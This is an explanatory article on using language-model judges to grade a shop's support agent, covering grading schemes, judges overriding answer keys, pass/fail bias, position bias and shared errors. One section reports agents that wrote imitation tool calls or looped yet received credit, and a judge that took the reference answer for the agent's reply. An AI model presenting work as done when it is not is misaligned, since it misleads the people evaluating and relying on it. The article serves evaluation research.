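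Longer instructions do not always help. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tried four prompts in *Judging the Judges*, the longest about seven times the length of the shortest. The choice of prompt made little difference to how often the three strongest judges agreed with people, but the weaker judges tended to do worse with more detailed instructions. Those models are now old, but if a team uses a small model to save money, a short prompt is worth trying as well as a detailed one.

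Other testers use a scale. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a method in which the judge gives a score of 0, 2 or 4 twice, with the two answers in a different order each time. Each score is divided by 4, and the two are averaged. A result of 0.5 can be hard to interpret, because the judge may have seen a partial match both times or given 0 once and 4 once.

### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

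The three verdicts in the shop's prompt come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call a reply correct if it contains the whole expected answer and does not contradict it. A reply is incorrect if it contradicts the expected answer, even tentatively. If a reply neither contains the whole expected answer nor contradicts it, the judge marks it "not attempted".

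One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The expected answer is Wout Weghorst. The answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect, and a reply that tells the user to look it up online counts as not attempted.

The third verdict separates agents that give wrong answers from agents that give none. Suppose the shop tries two agents on 100 questions:

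| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| **Agent B** | 78 | 22 | 0 |

Agent B gets more answers right, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong ones. Of the questions each agent attempted, A got 87.5% right and B 78%. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones in an *F-score*:

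F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

where *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Both agents score about 0.78.

Wei and colleagues point out that this score rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure. They suggest an alternative in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *p* points, and an unattempted question earns nothing. With *p* = 2, Agent A averages 0.50 points per question and Agent B 0.34. To choose *p*, the shop has to decide how many correct answers make up for one wrong one.

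The researchers read 300 of the grader's verdicts and disagreed with two. In a separate check, the grader rejected 56 of 1,000 human-written answers, and 15 of those were correct.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google revised both the questions and the grader. To find the grader's weak points, they had it mark each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose marks varied most. In the new prompt, they told the grader to ignore extra information that does not contradict the expected answer. They also changed the verdict on a reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one, from incorrect to not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) still uses the three verdicts but treats extra information more strictly.

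### Rules for the hard cases

The table applies the shop's prompt to replies about the opened headphones.

| Case | Agent's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False addition | "14 days from delivery, or 30 if you keep the receipt." | Incorrect |
| Underspecified | "You can return them for a limited time." | Not attempted |
| Omits a detail the customer didn't ask for | "14 days." | Correct |
| Hedged, but commits | "I think it's 14 days from delivery, but please check." | Correct |
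| Names two options | "It's either 14 or 30 days." | Not attempted |
| Refusal | "I can't find the return period." | Not attempted |
| Hedged wrong answer | "Probably 30 days, but policies can change." | Incorrect |
| Different unit, same length | "Two weeks from delivery." | Correct |
| Similar unit, different length | "14 working days from delivery." | Incorrect |
| Possibly correct, but not in the key | "Until 10 January, because of our Christmas extension." | Incorrect until an employee checks it |

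**False additions.** Graders differ most over replies that add a false claim. The receipt example is easy to grade because the addition changes the return period. The claim about free postage is harder. Haas and colleagues would ignore it, while *Cortex* marks a reply incorrect if it adds any false claim. But the judge in *Cortex* is given only the question, the expected answer and the reply, so it would also need the shop's rule on postage to catch this claim.

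**Underspecified answers.** A judge may wrongly pass or wrongly fail an answer that leaves out detail. In the test by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 98% of wrong answers that named the wrong person or thing, but 34% of those that gave just part of the answer, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested answers about legislation, the judge failed a correct answer in 10.8% of all verdicts and passed a wrong one in 0.9%. It sometimes failed answers that agreed with the expected answer but gave less detail.

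The shop therefore has to state which details a reply must include. "14 days" passes because the customer asked only how long they have.

Haas and colleagues write the acceptable range into the expected answer. For a question whose answer is 8,282 volunteers, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 passes, so the judge accepts a reply of 8,333 that the old grader had rejected. They allow about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but require exact answers for counts of up to 50 and for a 14-day limit.

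**Refusals.** A judge may mistake a hedged wrong answer for a refusal. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean set of factual questions, reports that the grader too often marked wrong answers as not attempted. After the researchers added examples of this mistake to the prompt, the grader's agreement with human experts on which of the two verdicts applied rose from 75.3% to 97.6%. They checked this on only one model's replies, but a few well-chosen examples may help more than long general instructions.

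A judge that sees only the answer key will usually reject a correct answer that the key doesn't include. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that the key counted as wrong but annotators found correct. Judges that saw only the key gave these answers an average of 0.29 to 0.34 points out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that also saw retrieved facts.

When a judge found a match with the key, it was seldom wrong. Among 624 answers, yes-or-no judging against the key produced 5 false passes and 66 false fails. Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader, FactForm, that generally accepts a match and consults retrieved evidence only when it finds no match. It searches using only the question, so the agent's answer can't influence which evidence it finds. On the 384 answers in the earlier table, FactForm withheld 8% of the credit from correct answers, while the yes-or-no judge withheld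 20%. But FactForm also gave wrong answers more credit, 7% compared with 3%.

More simply, the shop can have an employee read the rejected answers and add the Christmas extension to the key if it is real. Giving the judge a fourth verdict, "cannot judge", for such cases may not help. In the development tests by Feng and colleagues, 79–89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, and the verdict often changed when they ran the judge again.

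### Grading a reply by its main action

Shops often already have thousands of expected answers in the replies that employees have sent to customers. These replies also contain greetings and other text that doesn't matter to the comparison. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba Cloud grades a support agent against such replies.

The judge receives a summary of the whole case, including how it ended, along with the conversation so far, the employee's reply and the agent's reply. It first extracts the *core action* from the employee's reply, such as asking for a domain name or providing a link. It then gives one of three grades:

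- *Consistent*: the agent takes the same action, or solves the problem in another way that fits how the case ended.
- *Partially consistent*: the agent is on the right track but leaves out important details or adds unnecessary ones.
- *Inconsistent*: the agent leaves out something essential or gives false information.

Suppose an employee thanked a customer for writing, explained that opened headphones can be returned within 14 days of delivery, and wished them a good weekend. The core action is giving the deadline. If the agent answered "Two weeks from delivery", its answer would be consistent with the employee's. "Opened electronics have a shorter return period" would be partially consistent, and "30 days" would be inconsistent.

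Liu and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the consensus of two experts more than 90% of the time, but they do not say how many replies they checked. The grades also measure more than correctness. A correct but long-winded reply may be graded only partially consistent, and a reply that reveals that the agent is an AI is graded inconsistent. Employees had also often given different or even contradictory replies to similar cases, so matching one employee's reply does not prove that the agent is right.

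The shop also has to decide whether a partially consistent reply passes. For one version of Alibaba's agent, counting these replies as passes raised the score by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the product.

### Splitting a task into criteria

Some tasks have too many requirements for a single comparison. ShellBench tests agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or replying to an email, and uses a judge for 90 of them. It splits the requirements for each of the 90 into short true-or-false statements, usually seven or eight. Some concern correctness and others safety, such as not revealing private information. The agent passes a task only if every statement is true.

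The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, inspects the agent's finished work and grades one criterion at a time. It does not see the reference answer, but the criteria contain the facts it needs. In one task, the agent must use a folder of 180 files to choose a restaurant for four friends. One criterion names the correct restaurant, and others cover allergies, the budget and the time by which one friend must be back online.

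A strict rule like this can hide how often the main answer is right. Of 846 attempts at the restaurant task, 828 chose the correct restaurant, but only 220 met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because they did not name all the required source files. The user had asked for the files, so the criterion is fair, but the 26% pass rate is a poor measure of how well agents choose restaurants.

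For the headphones, the shop could write three criteria:

- The reply gives the customer 14 days to return the headphones.
- It does not count the 14 days from any date other than delivery.
- It does not promise free return postage.

The third would catch the false claim about postage that the shop's single prompt might miss, but only if someone thought to write it.

Koc and colleagues had people grade 290 of these criterion decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. For the 278 with a clear human label, the judge's verdict matched the label 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. The human labels matched 186 of the judge's 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80%). For the safety criteria, they matched 10 of 17 fails, a very small sample.

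The study compared verdicts on single criteria, not on whole tasks, where mistakes accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its mistakes are independent. If an answer must pass every criterion, the judge would fail a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). A tester who uses this rule should therefore have a person check answers that failed only one criterion.

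## How the judge gets the comparison wrong

The shop's prompt tells the judge to treat the expected answer as correct and not to work out its own. Some judges still reject an answer that plainly matches the expected answer, because the expected answer contradicts a fact they learned in training.

### When the key contradicts what the judge has learned

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving judges wrong keys on purpose. One of their questions asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original key is "Shere Khan", and the researchers swapped it for "Bing Russell", the answer to an unrelated question. They wrote one answer to match each key, which gave four pairings:

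| | Answer says Shere Khan | Answer says Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| **Key says Shere Khan** | Correct | Incorrect |
| **Key says Bing Russell** | Incorrect | Correct |

The judge's task is only to compare two texts, even in the bottom row, which looks absurd. A team that writes its own answer keys needs a judge that will do this even when the key is surprising.

The questions came from four datasets, three with about 1,000 questions each and one with 452. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded the pairings at temperature 0, using the SimpleQA prompt, the source of the shop's three verdicts. In a *random swap*, the wrong key was an answer of the same type from another question, as in the Bing Russell example. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 invented a believable wrong key. For a question about what Iceland is made of, it replaced "volcanoes" with "glaciers".

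The largest drops came on SciQ, a set of science questions. With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than giving every answer the same verdict. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The next table shows how often several judges gave the right verdict on SciQ after a random swap.

| Judge | Answer matches the swapped key (should pass) | Answer matches the original key (should fail) |
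|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o marked nearly every answer wrong, including 86% of those that agreed with the key. Qwen2.5-72B more often graded from memory, and accepted 77% of the answers that contradicted the key but matched the original fact. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the ordinary one. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

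Several results suggest that the judge's memory causes the drop. When the researchers replaced the key with the judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared. Wrong keys that were famous names caused larger drops than obscure names did, and questions about fast-changing facts caused smaller drops than questions about permanent ones. The first result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only questions where the judge's answer differed from the original key, and the judge may have known less about those questions to begin with.

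Lee and colleagues also read 50 explanations from cases where asking the judge to reason had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge openly overrode the key. On the question about Mowgli, it wrote that the key was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then failed an answer that matched the key, Bing Russell.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost on SciQ when the key changed, so lower numbers are better.

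| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to rely only on the key | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Shown worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Told to reason first, with a vote over several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Bluntly telling the judge to follow the key reduced the loss on all four datasets but did not eliminate it. Having the judge reason before giving a verdict helped when the key was plausible but usually made things worse when it was absurd. Voting across repeated judgments did not fix the errors on absurd keys, because the judge's reasoning tended to lead to the same objection each time.

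Random swaps overstate the risk for an ordinary tester, whose wrong or surprising expected answers will seldom be as strange as Bing Russell. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points depending on the dataset, and many other judges lost fewer than 5 on three of the four datasets. The newest judge in the study was almost unaffected. But teams often use a small or old model as the judge to save money, and those models need testing.

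### Private facts, changed facts and wrong keys

The shop's return rules are private, so the judge did not learn them in training and cannot check the key against them. The results on obscure names and fast-changing facts suggest that it will usually accept the key's "14 days from delivery". The judge is more likely to make a mistake when a private rule resembles something widely known. If most shops allow 30 days, it could treat 30 days as the sensible answer, although nobody has measured this for return policies.

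A fact that changed recently after staying the same for years may be riskier than one that changes every week, because the judge will have seen the old version many times and may have learned it firmly. India's tax on share gains may be an example, since GPT-4.1 kept applying the old rule in the earlier test. A judge with the same outdated knowledge might mark an agent wrong for correctly using the new rate. The swap experiment did not test real changes in the law, so this is an inference from how the judges treated stable facts.

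The shop can run a small version of the experiment on its own records. A tester takes 20 of them, changes "14 days" to "21 days" in both the key and a matching reply, and checks whether the judge passes the reply. The tester then pairs the altered key with the original reply, which the judge should fail. If the judge gets many of these wrong, the shop needs a different judge, or at least a firmer instruction to follow the key.

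The same habit can lead a judge to pass a correct answer when the key is wrong. If someone had typed "glaciers" by mistake as the key to the question about Iceland, the judge might still pass an agent that correctly answered "volcanoes". On the SciQ questions with plausible wrong keys, Qwen2.5-72B passed 59% of the answers that matched the original key, but on the other three datasets it passed only 8–27% of them. GPT-4o passed 6% of them on SciQ and failed 40% of the answers that agreed with the wrong key. A tester can't rely on the judge to overrule a wrong key, and a judge that does so without reporting it leaves the mistake in place for the next test. It would be more useful for the judge to follow the key in its verdict and report the conflict separately.

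Judges may not report such conflicts even when the prompt gives them a way to. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an outdated document. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, and the official index of which RFC replaced which. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. The researchers also deleted half the entries from a record of replacements and, in some tests, showed the judge a line from it. For a deleted entry, the line wrongly described the old document as "in force".

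| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught when the record wrongly said "in force" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

These judges relied too heavily on the supplied information, the opposite of GPT-4o's fault in the swap experiment. The difference may come from the tasks. The swapped keys contradicted facts that the judges had learned, whereas here the judges had to infer from two abstracts that one document had replaced the other. Judges may favor supplied text over such an inference, but not over a fact they have learned well. Because the studies also used different models, this explanation remains untested.

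Rewording the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete helped the first three catch most of the errors they had started to miss, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still in force. When Shah and colleagues gave the judges a way to report that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 outdated citations, while the other judges rarely or never used it.

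If the shop's records still label last year's returns page as current, a judge that sees both that label and the new page may pass an agent that quotes the old page. Someone has to keep the dates in the records correct, because the judge is unlikely to notice errors in them.

### Leaning towards passes or fails

A judge's mistakes are rarely split evenly between passing wrong answers and failing correct ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that judges leaned strongly towards passing. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had every model judge all of the feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

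Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Suppose a judge with exactly those rates grades 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| **Invalid** | 56 | 19 | 75 |

The judge is right 907 times, or about 91%, but a program that passed everything would be right 925 times. Only about a third of the 56 pieces the judge fails are actually invalid, so a fail is poor evidence of a fault. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the Singapore group behind the study, describes the judge's behavior as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

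Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. In the example, it would catch 40 of the 75 invalid pieces and wrongly fail about 150 valid ones. Its strictness would not save a tester much work, because most of the feedback it failed would be valid.

The task partly explains the leniency. The judge had no expected answer, because many different comments on a program can be useful. It had to work out what the student meant, what the code did and whether the suggested repair would help. Feedback can identify the right fault but propose a repair that doesn't work, and a judge that checks only the diagnosis will pass it.

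Using more judges did not remove the lean, since nearly all of them had it. A majority vote of the 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a *minority veto*, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, still less than a third, and recognised 95.5% of the valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four from the expert labels, so a team adopting the method would need its own labels.

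Missing verdicts added another error. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, often because the judge failed to match its verdicts to the right pieces of feedback. The majority vote required eight judges to say "valid", so a missing verdict had the same effect as a vote against. Before the missing labels were repaired, the vote misjudged one model's share of valid feedback by 14.8 points. After the researchers repaired most of them, its largest error was 4.8 points. The veto counted only explicit rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

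The judge in *Beyond Case Law* leaned the other way. GPT-4o graded answers to questions about Korean fire-safety law against official replies from the National Fire Agency, and people graded the same answers:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: wrong** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The figures are shares of all answers, so they need converting before they can be compared with the Singapore results. The judge recognised 85% of the correct answers (61.2 out of 72.0) and caught 97% of the wrong ones (27.1 out of 28.0). It put accuracy at 62.1%, about ten points below the human figure. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, so the judge was strict even with answers from its own model.

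The judge's prompt may have encouraged it to fail correct but shorter answers, because it told the judge to pass an answer only if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. When the official reply was brief, the judge also tended to fail answers that gave more specific detail, apparently because it treated anything missing from the official reply as suspect. The few answers it wrongly passed included general ones that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

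Much of the contrast is probably due to whether the judge has an expected answer. A judge without one can pass a wrong answer because it looks plausible, while a judge with one can fail a correct answer because it doesn't resemble the expected one. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and prompts, so they can't establish this on their own. But the earlier experiment on solar cells, which varied only what the judge saw, supports this explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 accepted far more wrong answers when it had no expected answer. Feng and colleagues' judges, which had an expected answer, also made many more false fails than false passes.

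Where the shop should look for mistakes depends on whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. If it is as strict as the one for fire-safety law, an employee who rereads the failed answers, 379 out of every 1,000, will find 108 that are correct. Only 9 wrong answers will remain among the passes. If the judge is as lenient as those in Singapore, most of its errors are among the passes, and the employee would have to read 944 pieces to find 56 bad ones. Knowing both rates also lets the shop correct the agent's overall score, but not identify which verdicts were wrong.

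### Credit for work the agent didn't do

When an agent has to produce a file or take an action, a judge may pass it even if it only describes the work. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks from 22 older benchmarks. A program alone scored some of the runs, and a judge helped score 4,096 others. The judge saw the task, a summary of what the agent did, the finished files and a list of scoring criteria.

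The researchers suspected that some of the credit was undeserved, so they wrote rules to flag runs with little evidence of work. The rules were based on criteria such as how much text the agent had produced, whether it had used a tool and whether it had written a file, and they flagged 182 runs. A second judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the full record of each flagged run and found that 143 had received credit without support.

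| What happened | Models run locally | Commercial models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of room | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| The judge took text from the scoring criteria for the agent's answer | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but ran nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time but still received credit | 1 | 3 | 4 |
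| **Total** | **124** | **19** | **143** |

The total is 3.5% of the runs that the judge helped to score. Based on the number of tasks each model attempted, the share is about 10% for the locally run models and 0.7% for the commercial ones. The judge therefore overrated the weaker agents most, and relying on it would have led a tester to underestimate the gap between the two groups. The local models also all had to fit on one graphics card, which left them much less room for text than many of them could have used. That limit may have caused some of the endless loops.

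In one run, the agent was given a picture of a book and had to identify the disease that killed its author, then save the answer in a file. It named the right disease, but only inside text that imitated a command for writing a file. No command ran and no file was created, yet the judge gave full marks. A program that checked whether the file existed would have caught this.

Another case is more relevant to comparing replies with a reference answer. The agent had to find unusual values in a table of places. The table gave one place an area of 100,000 square kilometres and another a population of 1, but the agent replied that it had found nothing unusual. The judge was given a reference answer that listed both values. It mistook this for the agent's reply and praised the agent for identifying them.

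A judge in the shop could make the same error, since its prompt contains "14 days from delivery" just above the agent's reply. If the agent writes "I can't find the return period", the judge may report that the reply gives 14 days. The shop can guard against this by having the judge quote the part of the reply that its verdict is based on, and having a program check that the quote appears in the reply. Clear labels around the key and the reply may also help, although the benchmark did not test either remedy.

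The 143 cases are a minimum, because the second judge read only the runs that the rules had flagged. The audit could only lower scores, so it did not count work that the first judge had wrongly failed. To check the corrections, Liu and colleagues had experts score 100 runs on a scale from 0 to 1. The first judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the corrected scores differed by half as much, 0.049.

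For actions such as refunds, the shop can avoid the problem by having a program check the order database. The judge then assesses only what the agent told the customer.

### Stable verdicts can be wrong

Running the judge again to confirm a doubtful verdict only checks agreement, and a judge, like an agent, can repeat the same mistake. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured both stability and bias in 21 judges from nine companies, collecting about 541,000 judgments across three benchmarks. They used temperature 0 and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it.

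Most of the tests showed the judge two answers, A and B, and asked which was better. *Test–retest reliability* measures how well the judge's verdicts agree when it sees the same pair again, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. *Position bias* measures whether it favours an answer because of where it appears. To find it, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and computed

bias = |*P*(A wins) − 0.5|

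where *P*(A wins) is the share of comparisons won by whichever answer came first. Each answer appears first once and second once, so a judge that ignored position would let the first position win half the time and score zero. One that always chose the first answer would score 0.5, and its test–retest reliability would be perfect.

Two of the 21 judges combined high reliability with substantial position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992, and the largest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. These biases could not be detected from the reliability scores alone. High reliability did not always come with bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias, 0.002. Norman and colleagues advise confirming that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a judge with a reliability above 0.95.

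The order of the answers can also matter more when the comparison is hard. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the median judge changed its verdict on about 9% of pairs in MT-Bench, where people had chosen the chatbot answer they preferred, and about 17% in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

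The study also shows that a judge can have a high agreement rate and still be mediocre. On MT-Bench, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which the researchers give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, but the kappa appears to include them, so some of the gap probably reflects poor agreement between judges and people on what counts as a tie.

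A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.283, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. A team that chose its judge from a ranking based on human preferences could easily pick one that is weak at recognising correct answers.

These figures do not apply directly to the shop's judge, which compares one reply with a key instead of choosing between two answers. The order of the texts in its prompt could still affect the verdict, and the tester can check this by putting the key before the reply in one run and after it in the next. For both kinds of judge, repeating the same comparison cannot reveal a consistent bias, such as favouring the first answer, failing any reply longer than the key or relying on memory over the record. To find one, the tester has to change the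 input in a way that should not affect the verdict, or compare the judge's verdicts with a person's.

### How many verdicts to collect

Some of a judge's errors vary from run to run. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In their own tests at temperature 0, the average reliability of 16 judges was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Taking the majority of several verdicts on each reply removes part of this noise.

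How much error it removes depends on how many of the judge's errors recur on every run and how many vary between runs. Suppose the shop's judge grades 100 replies. It grades 90 correctly on every run and 5 incorrectly on every run. For each of the other 5, it has a 70% chance of being right, independently on each run.

| Verdicts per reply | Right verdicts expected after a majority vote |
|---|---|
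| 1 | 93.5 |
| 3 | 93.9 |
| 5 | 94.2 |
| 9 | 94.5 |
| Unlimited | 95.0 |

Voting over nine verdicts costs nine times as much as using one and judges about one more reply in 100 correctly. No number of repeats fixes the 5 stable errors. If the judge were right less than half the time on the unstable replies, voting would make its verdicts on them less accurate, as it does for an agent's answers under the same condition.

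Repeated verdicts do more to steady the agent's score. With one verdict per reply, the number of passes in this example would vary by about one between gradings (a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 1.02). Averaging three verdicts per reply cuts that to about 0.6. This matters when the shop compares two versions of its agent on the same 100 questions, because a one-point improvement could come from variation in the judge's verdicts alone. A ten-point difference is too large to come from that variation, so one verdict per reply is enough.

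The shop can also use repeated verdicts to decide which replies an employee should read. Three verdicts will disagree on an unstable reply 63% of the time, so they should expose about 3 of the 5. They will agree on all 5 stable errors, so the employee should also read a random sample of the replies on which the verdicts agreed.

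## When the agent, the answer key and the judge share a mistake

A judge can compare two answers accurately and still pass a wrong one. Suppose the shop has a language model write its expected answers from the help pages, to save the returns manager's time. For the opened headphones, the model finds the general returns page, as the agent did, and writes "30 days". The agent replies "30 days", and the judge correctly reports a match. The two answers match only because both rely on a page that doesn't apply to opened headphones.

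### What decides how many errors get through

Assume for now that the judge never makes a mistake in comparing. A wrong answer then passes only if the key contains the same wrong answer, so the share of the agent's wrong answers that pass is

*s* = *P*(key gives the agent's answer | agent is wrong)

where the bar means "given that". The key's overall error rate is a different number. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the shop can choose between two keys that each contain 50 errors. A person wrote one key, and its errors have nothing to do with the agent's. A model wrote the other from the pages that the agent searches, so many of its errors overlap with the agent's.

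| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the key | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, on questions the agent gets wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Of these, with the agent's wrong answer (false passes) | 2 | 40 |
| Correct answers marked wrong (false fails) | 45 | 10 |
| Agent's measured accuracy (true accuracy 90%) | 85.7% | 93.0% |

Both keys are 95% correct, but *s* is 2% for one and 40% for the other. The key with overlapping errors seems better in daily use because it produces 70 failures for employees to look into instead of 143, and only 10 of the 70 are caused by errors in the key. A shop that chose the key its employees had to correct least often would choose the wrong one.

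The key's overall error rate does limit *s*. A key can't repeat more of the agent's mistakes than it has errors, so *s* is at most *P*(key wrong) / *P*(agent wrong), which is 50% here. This limit rises as the agent improves. If the agent got only 50 questions wrong, a key with 50 errors could pass all 50 wrong answers.

Real judges also pass some wrong answers that don't match the key. If that happens with probability *e*, and the judge always passes a match, the share of wrong answers that get through is

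*f* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*

With *e* at 5%, *f* is about 7% for the key with unrelated errors and 43% for the key with related errors. A perfect judge would lower the 43% only to 40%. A better judge or a panel of judges can reduce *e* but not *s*.

### How often models make the same mistake

The best evidence on how often models make the same mistakes comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 have no publicly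 known connection, yet they chose the same option on 99.87% of the Helm questions they both missed.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what made the overlap larger. Two models from the same company overlapped more, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their overlap was about 13 points higher on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. One possible reason is that some wrong options are closer to the truth, and better models tend to choose those. The models studied are now old, but since overlap rose with accuracy, there is little reason to expect less of it among newer ones.

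Models also share mistakes when they write their own answers. *Consensus is Not Verification* reports that when several models missed a question in MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. How often a single model repeated a wrong answer depended on the questions. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of its wrong responses on MATH and 20–63% on the harder AIME problems, depending on the model.

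Shared misconceptions can't explain all of this. The same researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models still correlated at up to 0.35. A tendency to pick certain letters could inflate the overlap on multiple-choice tests without affecting a key written in free text. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for common patterns in the errors of 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, letter preference was the largest. But that pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference probably accounts for little of the overlap between stronger models.

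### Why some studies find little overlap

Tan and colleagues reported a figure of 9.6% for errors that Llama-3.1-70B shared with Qwen2.5-14B, while Kim and colleagues reported 60%. Much of this gap can come from what each study counted. Suppose one model makes 100 errors that it repeats on every run. A second model answers 70 of those questions correctly, makes the same mistake on 18 and makes a different mistake on 12. On 10 of the 18, it repeats that mistake on every run. The two models then give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong (18 of 30), but only 10% of the first model's errors are ones the second model also makes on every run (10 of 100).

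| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, among questions both models miss (Kim and colleagues) | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| Same wrong answer on every run, among all the first model's repeated errors (Tan and colleagues) | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Same wrong answer in a key that the second model writes (*s*) | 18 / 100 | 18% |

The same pair of models can therefore produce both a high and a low figure, and neither is the one the shop needs. Kim and colleagues left out the questions that the second model got right, where its key would reveal the agent's errors. Tan and colleagues left out errors that the second model makes only sometimes, although a key written in one attempt could contain them.

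The studies differ in other ways too. Tan and colleagues' models answered in free text, which allows many more wrong answers, and the 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models from different companies. Kim and colleagues averaged over thousands of pairs of models, some of them closely related.

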